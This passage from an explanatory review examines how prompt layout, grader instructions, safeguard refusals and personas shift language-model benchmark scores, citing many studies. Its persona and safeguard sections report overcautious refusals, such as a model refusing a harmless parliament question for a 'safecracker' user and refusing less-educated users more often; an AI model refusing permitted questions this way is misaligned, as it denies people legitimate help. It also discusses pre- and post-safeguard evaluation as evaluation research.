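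The study's headline figure, a move of up to eight places, is larger because it includes a harsher change, in which the researchers made the same letter the right answer to every question. When that letter was B, Llama-2-7B-chat, which tends to choose B, rose from tenth place to second. In the full results, Llama-2-7B rose even further, from last place to first, when the answer was always A. No real benchmark has the same right answer throughout, so these are stress tests of a model's preference for a letter or position. Some changes had almost no effect. For example, ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:" moved scores by at most 1.4 points.

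Alzahrani and colleagues recommend hybrid scoring as a compromise, because it usually reduces the preference for particular letters while still showing the model all the options. They admit that it doesn't make rankings fully stable. It also lowered every model's MMLU score by 4 to 17 points compared with symbol scoring, although the models' knowledge hadn't changed. Lower scores may be acceptable for ranking models, but they're a drawback in a test like WMDP, where a low score is taken as a sign of safety.

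### Grading by another model

Companies don't always give outsiders access to their models' probabilities, so evaluators often have to work from written replies. If a rigid scoring rule marks correct replies as wrong more often under some prompts than others, the model will look more sensitive to prompts than it is.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring rule. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, using GPT-4o to paraphrase the original prompts. They scored the results with the usual automatic rule, if there was one, and with a grading model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the correct answer and the reply. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the automatic rule compared option probabilities, and they used it only for the four open models.

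On ARC-Challenge, the school science test, the open model Gemma-2-9B scored from 25% to 90% under the automatic rule, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points with that rule and half a point with the grading model.

Rankings became steadier too. The next table gives the average rank correlation between templates.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Automatic rule | Grading model |
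|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

MATH is a set of mathematics problems with free-form answers. Its automatic scoring rule simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, and it was as steady as the grading model. A program can therefore grade answers well if it recognises the different forms a right answer can take.

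Hua and colleagues conclude that the way evaluators mark answers may cause more of the measured prompt sensitivity than the models themselves do. Their results support this for average scores on the easier tests, but on the multiple-choice tests the comparison changed the form of the answers as well as the marking. The automatic rule used probabilities and the grading model used written replies, so some of the improvement may come from letting the tested model write out an answer.

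Results on individual GPQA Diamond questions also vary much more than the averages. Human annotators marked Gemma-2's replies to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The model was consistently right or consistently wrong on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions but only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. On the other 48%, it was right under some templates and wrong under others. Many of these changes cancel out in the overall score, as Sadrieh found with differently worded instructions.

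### Rewording the grader's prompt

The prompt given to a grading model can also affect its judgments. When Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the grader on ARC-Challenge, each model's average score changed by less than a point. This comparison did not test different wordings of the grading instructions, though.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, reworded the instructions on HarmBench, a safety benchmark. HarmBench consists of 400 requests for harmful content, and its score is the share of replies that a grader classifies as harmful. It measures how often a model complies with harmful requests and, unlike an exam, has no answer key.

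Zhang collected one reply per request from each of six models and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them all using 12 prompts. Half the prompts told the grader to assess each claim in a reply separately, and half asked for one overall judgement. Half of each kind also gave the grader the persona of an experienced safety expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

The same DeepSeek V3 replies were counted as harmful between 13.3% and 37.5% of the time depending on the scoring instructions, a spread of 24 points. The average spread across the six models was 13.4 points, and the smallest was 2.1, for GPT-4.1. Most of the variation came from incidental wording. The expert persona lowered the average harmful rate only from 12.9% to 11.4%, while three versions of the same instructions could give DeepSeek V3 harmful rates 20 points apart.

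The effect was concentrated in copyright requests, which make up a quarter of HarmBench. The share of replies to these requests judged harmful varied by up to 40 points between prompts, which alone can move the overall rate by about 10 points. For chemical and biological requests, the difference was 4.3 points. Zhang had no human labels to show which prompt was most accurate, so the study measures how much the results differed between prompts, not how accurate they were.

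These results limit Hua and colleagues' conclusion more than they contradict it. A grader with an answer key only has to check whether a reply matches the listed answer, such as "carbon dioxide", while a grader without one has to decide what counts as harmful, and its instructions can change that decision. Exam scores should therefore depend less on the wording of the grader's instructions, although neither study tested this directly. An open-ended question about a laboratory procedure probably falls somewhere in between, because several answers may be partly right. Zhang suggests that evaluators publish the exact grading prompt and consider reporting the range of results across several wordings.

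### Refusals on hazardous questions

Developers train models to refuse requests that could help someone cause serious harm, and some also use separate programs to block such requests. A refusal leaves the evaluator without an answer to mark. Suppose a test has 100 hazardous questions, and a model refuses 30 and answers 56 of the other 70 correctly. The evaluator could report any of these scores:

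- 56%, if a refusal counts as wrong.
- 80%, if the evaluator leaves out the refused questions.
- 76%, if a second model takes over the refused questions and gets 20 of them right.

The first score fairly reflects what an ordinary user gets from the model, but it understates what the model knows. Further safety training could lower it to 30% without removing any of that knowledge. The 80% may also be inaccurate, because the refused questions may be harder than the rest. The 76% measures a combination of two models.

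Whether a model refuses depends a lot on the form of the question. It can't refuse under symbol scoring, because the evaluator only compares the probabilities of the answer letters. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that even leading commercial models almost never refused WMDP's multiple-choice chemistry questions. The researchers then had GPT-4o turn the questions into open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classified as unsafe. OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 10 to 15% of these, and GPT-4o with about half.

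Bowen and colleagues also made helpful-only versions of several open Llama models and compared them with the originals.

| Model | Version | Multiple-choice accuracy (%) | Open-ended refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | original | 54 | 80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | helpful-only | 52 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | original | 64 | 46 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | helpful-only | 64 | 8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | original | 66 | 64 |
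| Llama-3.3-70B | helpful-only | 66 | 21 |

The helpful-only versions scored about the same as the original models on the multiple-choice questions, so the originals had the same knowledge but refused to use it when the request looked dangerous. On the open-ended questions, one helpful-only model gained 8 points and others lost up to 10. Bowen and colleagues have little confidence in those scores, which come from only 39 questions and an automatic grader that sometimes gave inconsistent results.

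### When safeguards block exam questions

By 2026, multiple-choice questions no longer reliably avoided refusals. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June with classifiers, separate programs that screened every prompt for topics such as biology and cybersecurity. Flagged prompts never reached the model, and evaluators using Anthropic's API received a refusal unless they chose to have the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead.

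*Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond in two ways. The score was 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.6% when refusals counted as wrong, which lowered Fable 5's rank from second to 94th. The 37.6-point difference is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly. Fable 5 therefore answered at most 62.4% of the questions and got at least 89% of those right.

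Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the refusals mainly affected four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Vals AI's overall index, which averages many kinds of task, fell only from 75.1% to 74.9%, so a reader who saw only that score wouldn't have noticed the problem. The same thing happened with the next version. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that other models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks in one test, and that counting those tasks as failures lowered the score from 22.9% to 10.7%. The overall index fell by 1 point.

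Evaluators handled the refusals differently. Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, found that Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, and published the combined score. In Anthropic's own apps, the switch happened automatically and appeared only in a log, so an evaluator who didn't check the log could credit Fable 5 with another model's answers.

### Scores before and after safeguards

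Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic didn't release to the public. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93% on ProgramBench, a programming test, while Fable 5's classifiers blocked the tasks. Testing only Fable 5 would have revealed almost nothing about the underlying model's ability on these tasks.

This is why Bowen and colleagues want companies to report results from before and after safeguards. The test before safeguards, ideally on a helpful-only model, estimates what someone could do after getting round the refusals. People can do this with a jailbreak, which is a prompt that tricks a model into complying, or by training the model further or stealing it. The test after safeguards shows how well the refusals hold up for people using the released product. The two results together suggest different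 decisions:

| Before safeguards | After safeguards, the model mostly refuses | After safeguards, the model mostly complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Release is probably safe, even as an open model | Release may be safe, but a more capable successor will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous ability found | Restricted online access may be safe, but open release is not | The developer needs stronger safeguards before any release |

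Bowen and colleagues set an illustrative limit of 60% on WMDP chemistry. GPT-4o and o1 both exceeded it, scoring between 70% and 75%, so capability scores alone don't distinguish them. Because o1 refused most of the dangerous requests, restricted access to it might be acceptable, whereas GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards first.

Bowen and colleagues argue that testing refusals is useful preparation even when a model has no dangerous ability without safeguards, because the next model may have the ability and rely on the same safeguards. They are replying to the objection that one convincing result should be enough, since refusals hardly matter if the model lacks the ability. They concede that making a helpful-only version can be a security risk, because a thief could use it without defeating any safeguards. They propose strict limits on who can access it.

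A model labelled "helpful-only" may still refuse some questions. Bowen and colleagues' own version of Llama-3.3-70B refused 21% of the open-ended chemistry questions. They also criticise Anthropic for testing "low-refusal" models without reporting how often those models refused. If the remaining refusals count as wrong answers, even the test before safeguards will understate what the model can do.

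## Expert, identity and user personas

Many prompts begin by telling the model who it is. The botanist with twenty years of teaching experience in the earlier example is an expert persona, used in the hope that the model will answer like an expert. Identity personas give the model a trait with no bearing on the exam, such as a religion or a nationality, and user personas describe the person asking. In most experiments, personas change the average exam score by a few points at most, but in some they have lowered it by more than 20 points.

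### Three ways to measure the effect

Suppose a model scores 70% without a persona, and 71%, 70%, 69%, 69% and 61% with five different personas. The average with a persona is 68%, a loss of 2 points. The gap between the best and worst personas is 10 points, and an evaluator who kept only the best one would gain 1 point. Researchers could describe these results as a large effect or almost none, depending on which figure they report.

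The gap between the best and worst personas also grows with the number of personas tested, even when the differences are pure chance. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected gap is about 2.3 standard deviations with five personas and about 5.3 with 162, the number used in two of the main studies.

Choosing the best persona separately for each question gives an even more flattering score. Imagine that a model has no idea about a four-option question and makes a fresh guess under each of ten personas. The chance that at least one guess is right is

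1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

so the model would appear to know 94% of the answers on questions where it can only guess.

### Occupations and identities

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles on 2,410 MMLU questions. Of these roles, 112 were occupations and most of the others were relationships, such as mother or friend. Each role appeared as "You are a lawyer" and as "You are talking to a lawyer", and both forms had a variant with the word "Imagine". All nine models were open, and the largest were Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

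None of the 162 roles significantly improved accuracy compared with using no role. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. No role significantly changed Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy, while more roles lowered accuracy for Llama-3-70B than for the smaller models. Accuracy was slightly higher with roles that matched the subject than with other roles, and slightly higher when the prompt told the model who it was talking to instead of who it was.

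Taking the best role for each question raised accuracy significantly, but guessing alone would produce a gain of this kind. An evaluator would need to know the best role in advance to benefit. When Zheng and colleagues tried to predict the best role automatically, their methods often did no better than picking one at random.

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, also used 162 personas, but from a different list that includes demographic groups, political and religious beliefs, professions and named politicians. They tested seven models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, on three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and BBQ (questions that invite social stereotypes). They also ran 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" to measure how much scores vary with wording alone. For every model and test, scores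 varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases.

The largest gap was 38.6 points, for GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, where the best persona was "asexual person" and the worst was "person with fascism ideology". A model playing a fascist may well give the answers expected of a fascist, so this gap is weak evidence about typical personas or science exams. Averaged over the three tests, GPT-3.5's gap was 20.8 points. GPT-4 had the smallest gap of the seven models, 4.58 points, which also appears to be an average over the tests rather than a result for MMLU alone. On the bell-curve assumption, a gap of 4.58 points among 162 personas corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so roughly two thirds of the personas would have scored within a point of GPT-4's average.

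To check whether expert personas do better in their own field, Luz de Araujo and Roth averaged each persona's score over the models and ranked the personas. In the table, 1 is the best rank.

| Expert personas | No persona, on the expert's subject | Average expert, same subject | Best expert, same subject | Average expert, all of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 2 | 4 | 1 | 75 |
| Technology | 22 | 22.7 | 5 | 60.3 |
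| Psychologist | 3 | 1 | 1 | 56 |
| Health | 1 | 58.6 | 4 | 90.6 |

On MMLU as a whole, prompting without a persona worked best. Expert personas ranked much higher within their own subjects than they did overall, and in three of the four subjects at least one expert beat the prompt without a persona, though in law and computer science this depends on picking the best expert after seeing the results. In health, the fourth subject, none of the eleven medical personas beat the prompt without one.

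Identity personas can also lower a score by causing refusals. Luz de Araujo and Roth quote an example from Gupta and colleagues (2024), in which a model playing a physically disabled person produced an apology for being unable to do mathematical calculations. The refusal reflected a stereotype, but the scoring program would have recorded it as a lack of mathematical ability.

### Names and favourite colours

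In *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), the same two researchers and two colleagues ran a larger test, with nine open Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and 27 tasks, 14 of them subjects from MMLU-Pro. They kept some expert personas, such as "an expert in biology", the same for a whole task. A language model wrote others to suit each question, at three levels of detail. A history question might get an expert in history, in ancient history or in Minoan civilisation.

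The expert persona helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did best with the middle level of detail, which improved its performance on 37% of the tasks and harmed it on none. With the narrowest experts, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of the tasks and better on half as many.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues then gave the models irrelevant details, such as "Your name is Yumi" or "Your favorite color is green". These often lowered accuracy, in the worst case by almost 30 points. The measure keeps only the worst name or colour in each set, so it would tend to be slightly negative by chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain a loss that large. Some of the loss may come from replies that the pattern-matching program couldn't parse. The researchers also tried instructions designed to make models ignore irrelevant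 details, but these worked only for the largest models.

None of these three experiments included a 2026 frontier model. They suggest that an expert label is unlikely to reveal much hidden knowledge, and that an evaluator can't assume an irrelevant detail is harmless without checking.

### Two conflicting studies from 2026

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas consistently lowered MMLU scores. They wrote 12 personas in three lengths, from a label such as "You are a mathematician" to a description of the expert's training, priorities and habits in about 150 tokens (words or pieces of words). One model, apparently Qwen2.5-7B, scored 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest.

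In *Cognitive Enhancement*, Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used one short instruction that told models "You are an expert in the field of [subject]" and asked them to answer from professional knowledge and give only the letter. Qwen3-32B, the largest of the six models, improved from 84.1% to 85.6% on MMLU. It did better in 34 of the 57 subjects, worse in 14 and the same in 9. A split as uneven as 34 to 14 would be rare if gains and losses were equally likely. For Qwen3-4B the split was 27 to 26, which is consistent with chance.

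The table compares the MMLU results. For Hu and colleagues, it shows the personas they matched to each group of subjects.

| Study | Model | No persona (%) | Expert persona (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | −1.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | −2.7 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | −22.1 |
| | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.1 | 50.5 | −2.6 |
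| | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 34.4 | −18.2 |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 58.8 | 58.9 | +0.1 |
| | Llama3-8B | 61.1 | 61.8 | +0.7 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 75.6 | 75.4 | −0.2 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 78.2 | 0 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 82.2 | 82.4 | +0.2 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 84.1 | 85.6 | +1.5 |

Zhuang and colleagues argue that stronger models benefit more, and their Qwen3 results fit this. But model size can't explain the disagreement between the studies. Both studies tested a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, and a persona's effect on the two Llama models differed by almost 23 points.

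Persona length explains a little of the effect on scores. Hu and colleagues found that the longest personas did 1.7 points worse than the shortest, but even a five-token label lowered the score by 3.6 points. The longer instruction used by Zhuang and colleagues never lowered an MMLU score by more than 0.2 points.

The rest of the difference probably comes from the prompt layout and the scoring. Hu and colleagues put the persona in the system prompt, followed it with five worked examples, and compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. Zhuang and colleagues gave no worked examples and told the model to reply with a letter. They also describe the answer as the most probable option, so the scoring rules may be more similar than they appear. But the instruction to "output only the letter" makes the model likely to begin its reply with a letter. After 150 tokens describing an expert's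 career, the model may be more likely to begin a paragraph, and the probabilities of the letters A to D are then a weaker measure of what it knows.

Two details in Hu and colleagues' results support this. Llama-3.1-8B's social science score fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is below chance, so the model may have been favouring particular answer letters. The persona was also the same "helpful assistant" used for miscellaneous subjects, where the score fell only from 74.2% to 68.0%. Personas unrelated to the subject lowered scores about as much as matched ones did, with Llama-3.1-8B averaging 49.1% across all 12 personas and 46.3% with the matched personas. The drop therefore seems to come from adding any persona, not from the expertise it describes.

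Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts. They point out that the models trained most heavily to obey system prompts lost the most on MMLU. The same models became more likely to refuse harmful requests. A "safety monitor" persona, for example, raised one model's refusal rate on a set of jailbreak prompts from 53.2% to 70.9%. Refusals are therefore a second way for a persona to lower scores on tests of hazardous knowledge.

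Their remedy, PRISM, keeps the useful part of a persona without a persona prompt. The model answers questions with and without personas and judges which answers are better. PRISM then uses the winning persona answers to train a small add-on, and a switch decides for each new question whether to use it. With PRISM, all five models stayed within half a point of their original MMLU scores. However, the method requires further training, so it doesn't help someone testing a finished model.

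The gains that Zhuang and colleagues report also have more than one possible explanation. They describe their baseline as the question presented directly. If it lacked the instruction to give only a letter, part of the improvement may come from that instruction. They suggest that a persona helps when the model correctly understands the role, and tested this by giving Qwen3-4B more detailed role descriptions in seven subjects, chosen because the short descriptions had done badly there. The loss from using a persona shrank from 9 points to 4 in anatomy and from 7 to zero in college physics. But a prompt that does unusually badly on a small set of questions will tend to score better after almost any rewording.

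Joining translations of the expert prompt in several languages raised Qwen3-32B's score further, to 88.4%. Repeating the prompt in one language gave 86.2% at best. The researchers didn't try joining translations of a prompt with no expert in it, so it's unclear how much the persona contributed.

Personas may help written answers more than exam answers. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared eight models with and without personas on open-ended tasks. The personas added expert depth but lowered strict instruction-following by 17 to 30 points in every model. If the same happens on an exam, an answer could have better content but still lose the mark for breaking the required format.

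The largest model in either MMLU study had 32 billion parameters, apart from a Mixtral model that Hu and colleagues used in part of their work, so neither result covers the 2026 frontier. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compares ten personas on questions about the culture of the Igbo people of Nigeria, and reports that the accuracy of frontier models varied by at most 0.8 points across personas.

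However, personas can affect scores even when the scores differ little from one persona to another. One model in that study scored 93.2% without a persona and lost five to six points under every persona. An evaluator who compared only the personas would have missed this drop. Llama-3.1-8B, which had lost 22 points in the MMLU test by Hu and colleagues, gained between 8.1 and 12.8 points under every persona, with the largest gain under the professor persona. The study attributes this to more careful answering, not added cultural knowledge. The same model gained so much in one experiment and lost so much in another that the test and the rest of the prompt must matter at least as much as the persona.

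### Describing the person who asks

Adapting the style of an answer to the person asking is often useful, but the correct option in a multiple-choice question is the same for everyone.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before questions from TruthfulQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The biographies differed in the user's education, command of English and country of origin. On TruthfulQA, all three models (GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B) were significantly less accurate when the biography described a less educated user than when there was no biography. On SciQ the differences were smaller, and for GPT-4 they weren't significant. Accuracy fell most for users described as both less educated and non-native English speakers.

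Refusals explain part of this for Claude. It refused to answer less educated, non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3-8B refused the same group less than 2% of the time, so their losses came mainly from wrong answers. Claude also refused questions on certain topics, including nuclear power, weapons and drugs, more often when the user was less educated and came from Iran or Russia. An evaluator testing hazardous knowledge would ask about such topics. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that language models wrote most of the biographies and that these exaggerate stereotypes, which may have made the effects larger than they would be with real users. All three models are from 2024 or earlier.

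Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, tested more kinds of user. Some personas matched the question, such as a trainee in biological rhythms asking about a pioneer of that field. Others were unrelated, such as an aspiring shipbroker asking the same question. The team drew the unrelated personas at random from a public collection and had the tested models write the matching ones. The six models were Claude Sonnet 3, Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.5, Llama 3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They answered up to 1,000 questions from each of five datasets, after two classifiers removed questions that might not have an objective answer.

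The table gives accuracy (%) on GPQA, the science question set that includes GPQA Diamond, and on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions with yes, no or maybe answers.

| Model | GPQA, no persona | GPQA, matching | GPQA, unrelated | PubMedQA, no persona | PubMedQA, matching | PubMedQA, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 31.2 | 29.6 | 27.6 | 40.2 | 47.6 | 18.1 |
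| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 36.9 | 38.7 | 34.2 | 45.0 | 48.2 | 36.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 54.7 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 53.2 | 55.0 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 30.8 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 39.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 63.6 | 60.4 | 63.1 | 49.4 | 50.8 | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.6 | 61.1 | 60.4 | 45.1 | 47.8 | 41.8 |

On GPQA, none of the changes was statistically significant. With 439 questions left after filtering, the standard error at 50% accuracy is about 2.4 points, so the experiment could have missed a real effect of two or three points. On PubMedQA, unrelated personas significantly lowered every model's score. Sonnet 3 lost 22 points, more than half its accuracy, while the more capable Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1 lost 3 to 4 points.

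Personas written to fit the questions raised most PubMedQA scores, significantly for three models. Some of the gain may come from hints in the personas. For example, one persona for a question about where a German scientist studied medicine was a graduate student researching German universities.

Akpinar and colleagues then analysed 2,000 cases in which an unrelated persona had changed whether the model answered correctly. In 868 of them, the model said it lacked knowledge that it had shown without the persona. In 206, it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the user. When a user described as a skilled safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli, the model replied that it couldn't help with illegal activities. In 35 cases, the model confused the user's identity with its own. When an orthodontist asked about a river, the model replied that its knowledge was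 limited to dentistry.

The rarity of such refusals may also help explain why GPQA scores hardly moved. GPQA is multiple-choice, and leading models rarely refused such questions in the tests by Bowen and colleagues. PubMedQA's questions are about medical research, so a cautious model can easily mistake them for requests for medical advice.

These losses occurred even though every prompt in the main tests included an instruction to be objective, accurate and concise. Unrelated personas changed Sonnet 3's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, by 89% of its original value without that instruction and by 58% with it. For Sonnet 3.5, the instruction reduced the change from 22% to 0.3%.

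Sonnet 3.5 still scored lower for some users. Its SimpleQA score fell from 31.5% to 16.0% for users described as very sceptical and to 14.5% for users described as gullible. On GPQA it scored 48.5% for users with a basic reading level, 6 points lower than with no persona. That difference was significant, but the researchers made 27 such comparisons on GPQA, and about one in twenty will look significant by chance.

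Later models in the study were mostly steadier than earlier ones. All six models have since been replaced, so these results don't show how the frontier models of 2026 respond to a user persona.

When a user persona lowers a score, the model may still have the knowledge. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) tested this on TruthfulQA with 18 user identities and found that accuracy changed with the stated identity. The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer is true. The probes were about equally accurate for all the identities, so the relevant information was still present inside the model. This doesn't show that the model could use the information in a reply, but it is a reason to retest a model without the persona before concluding from a low score that it lacks the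 knowledge.

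## Personality traits and low-ability roles

A persona can also describe someone who would do badly on the exam, such as a careless worker or a ten-year-old. If the model plays that role fully, the score measures the character's ability and understates the model's own. The effect varies a lot. One model's MMLU score fell by almost 17 points when it was given a careless personality, but models told to act like schoolchildren still answered nearly every question correctly.

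### Setting a personality in the system prompt

Psychologists often describe personality with five broad traits, called the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In September 2025, researchers published an experiment in which they used these traits to write system prompts for GPT-4.1, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.

Each prompt told the model to match a description made up of adjectives, each preceded by "extremely". The adjectives for high conscientiousness included "orderly", "hardworking" and "thorough", and those for low conscientiousness included "messy", "lazy" and "careless". A medium version asked for a trait that was neither high nor low. The 18 personality prompts covered three levels of each trait and three combinations of traits. The researchers compared each prompt with a neutral system prompt on MMLU,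 WMDP and several tests of honesty and ethics.

The models answered a standard personality questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5, as a check that they had adopted the assigned personality. GPT-4.1's conscientiousness was 4.05 with the neutral prompt, 5.00 with the high version and 1.10 with the low one. The other models' scores shifted in the same way. (The full results for Llama 4 Maverick repeat Llama-3-70B's questionnaire scores line for line, apparently by mistake, but a separate table of effect sizes implies a similar shift.) The models' answers therefore matched the personality in the prompt. This is weaker evidence that they worked differently, because a model told that it is lazy can agree with a statement about laziness without putting less effort into a task.

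### What low conscientiousness did to scores

The table shows how many percentage points each model's score changed when the low-conscientiousness prompt replaced the neutral one.

| Model | MMLU | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | WMDP cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −16.8 | −15.6 | −19.2 | −14.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | −8.0 | −10.7 | −10.3 | −3.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | −4.6 | −4.0 | −8.5 | −2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −2.7 | −2.5 | −8.6 | −3.0 |
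| DeepSeek V3 | −1.1 | −0.5 | −2.9 | −8.2 |

The researchers write that low conscientiousness causes substantial drops in general knowledge. This is a fair description of GPT-4.1 and Llama-3-70B, but not of Llama 4 Maverick or DeepSeek V3. They also report losses of 20 to 40 points on safety tests for all three models they discuss in detail, but the largest loss for one of these, Llama 4 Maverick, was 12.2 points on any test.

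High conscientiousness didn't raise scores. Only one of the 90 combinations of model and personality prompt produced a higher MMLU score than the neutral prompt, by 0.1 points. Most of the losses were small, which fits Hu and colleagues' finding that almost any persona can slightly reduce a model's accuracy.

The low-openness prompt is evidence against the idea that the role's low ability caused the large losses. Its adjectives included "unintelligent" and "unanalytical", which seem much more relevant to an exam than "messy". With that prompt, GPT-4.1 lost only 0.4 points on MMLU, and the largest loss for any model was 5.4 points.

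Low conscientiousness wasn't enough to explain the drops in score either. When a combined prompt asked for low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high extraversion, GPT-4.1 scored 1.17 for conscientiousness on the questionnaire, almost as low as with the low-conscientiousness prompt alone. Yet its MMLU score fell by just 0.9 points. Adding low agreeableness and high extraversion somehow removed nearly all of the drop seen with low conscientiousness alone.

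Some pleasant personalities lowered scores too. High extraversion, with adjectives such as "friendly", "talkative" and "cheerful", lowered DeepSeek V3's score on the cybersecurity part of WMDP from 70.4% to 57.1%. Its MMLU score fell by 1 point and its WMDP biology score by half a point. The cybersecurity part has almost 2,000 questions, so chance can't explain a 13-point drop, but the accuracy figures don't show whether the model picked wrong options, refused or gave answers that the scoring program couldn't read. This case matters more in practice than the lazy, careless worker, because a company might well give its product a friendly, talkative personality and test it that way.

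### The same personality in other words

The researchers repeated the comparison of high and low conscientiousness with changes to the prompt. They rewrote it in different tones, such as poetic or childlike, reordered the adjectives, changed the closing words and allowed some randomness in the model's replies. The averages were:

| Benchmark | High conscientiousness (%) | Low conscientiousness (%) | Gap (points) |
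|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.2 | 82.2 | 4.0 |
| WMDP biology | 84.9 | 82.3 | 2.6 |
| WMDP chemistry | 73.6 | 68.2 | 5.3 |
| WMDP cyber | 67.4 | 64.8 | 2.6 |

These averages cover only GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, with four sets of results for each. The MMLU gap is 6.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 1.8 for Llama 4 Maverick, so the four-point average doesn't describe either model well.

GPT-4.1's gap also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. The next table gives its scores for the four sets of results. The descriptions in the first column are the most likely meanings of the short codes that label the sets in the data files.

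| Prompt | MMLU, high (%) | MMLU, low (%) | WMDP chemistry, high (%) | WMDP chemistry, low (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, random sampling | 84.6 | 70.0 | 71.3 | 57.0 |
| Rewritten in other tones | 84.6 | 78.1 | 71.8 | 66.2 |
| Different closing words | 84.5 | 82.1 | 70.9 | 68.0 |
| Adjectives reordered | 84.6 | 83.4 | 71.6 | 69.0 |

The careless personality scored 14.6 points lower on MMLU than the conscientious one with the original wording, but only 1.2 points lower when the same adjectives were in a different order. On WMDP biology, reordering the adjectives removed the gap. Across the prompts rewritten in other tones, the careless personality's MMLU scores had a standard deviation of 11.5 points, so some versions must have lowered the score a lot and others only a little.

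The researchers conclude that the effect is robust to changes in the prompt. This is true of its direction, at least on MMLU, where the careless personality did worse in all eight sets. But for GPT-4.1, the size of the gap varied by a factor of 12, making this about as clear a case of prompt sensitivity as any caused by layout. The original low-conscientiousness prompt happened to be unusually damaging.

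An experiment that changed personality without a prompt somewhat supports the idea that the trait itself matters. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) describes how researchers raised or lowered each trait by altering the models' internal activity, so the order of adjectives in a prompt could not affect the results. High openness beat low openness on seven of eight benchmarks, and the results for conscientiousness matched predictions from human psychology equally often. Across all traits, 14 of 19 comparisons went in the predicted direction. If conscientiousness also had eight comparisons, these two traits account for all 14 matches, and none of the other three comparisons went as predicted. The counts include both tiny and large differences, so they don't show how much a trait can lower a score.

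### Large effect sizes and small gaps

The researchers describe the effect of conscientiousness on MMLU as large. They base this on Cohen's d, a common measure that divides the gap between two averages by the typical variation within each group:

d = (high average − low average) / pooled standard deviation

An effect size above 0.8 is conventionally considered large. In the worked example for MMLU, the effect size is (0.846 − 0.700) / 0.082, or about 1.78, but the results table lists it as 0.949.

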